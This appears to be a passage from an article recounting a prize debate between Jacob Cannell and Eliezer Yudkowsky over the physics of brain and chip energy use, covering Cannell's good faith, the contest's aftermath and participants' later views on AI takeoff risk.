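A reader in the prize thread thought both sides were strangely overconfident, since even physicists find the Landauer limit hard to interpret. This reader had distrusted the tile model from the beginning, but thought it matched real wires too closely to be a coincidence. They suspected that some other length of about a nanometre explained the match. That was a reasonable position before anyone had compared the model with long cables or low voltages.

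### The case for Cannell's good faith

The reader who advised Cannell to repost his argument also defended him against the charge of using a motte and bailey. The reader wrote that Cannell's posts could look like one, "but I don't think that's his rhetorical strategy". In the reader's view, Cannell had many thoughts about many of Yudkowsky's claims and had developed some of those thoughts much further than others.

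Cannell's conduct supports this. He named a measurement that would change his mind about wires, and then posted cable specifications that counted against him. He told Wentworth that he would look further into cooling and add a note to his post if he decided it needed correcting. The critic of his central claims apologised for being grouchy and thanked him for staying polite. Byrnes thought Cannell's model of wires was completely wrong, but thanked him for his "extraordinary patience" in explaining it.

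He also knew the subject well enough to keep specialists arguing for weeks. The reader who had checked his post privately was impressed by Byrnes's reply, but thought Cannell's best point was still that brains and chips use similar energy to send a signal despite having so little in common. The reader wanted an explanation based on simpler assumptions, which the capacitance formula for wires and nerve fibres largely provides.

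### After the contest

Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to hold a second contest, on Yudkowsky's views about nanotechnology, and one reader offered to contribute to the prize. Another doubted that Yudkowsky wanted a debate and asked who would defend his views. Someone suggested Drexler.

Neither Cannell nor Yudkowsky changed his conclusion during the dispute. Cannell narrowed his claim to conventional computers and then to a trade-off between energy and space, but he still thought a sudden foom unlikely. Yudkowsky did not revise his half-a-million figure in his comments in the prize thread.

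Two of the prizewinners have since taken opposite sides on AI risk. In 2025, Byrnes still expected better learning algorithms to cause a sudden takeoff. That November, Erdil and two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize argued against a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. Cannell had met the same difficulty in 2023, when Habryka told him that the doom model he had reconstructed wasn't the one Yudkowsky relied on.
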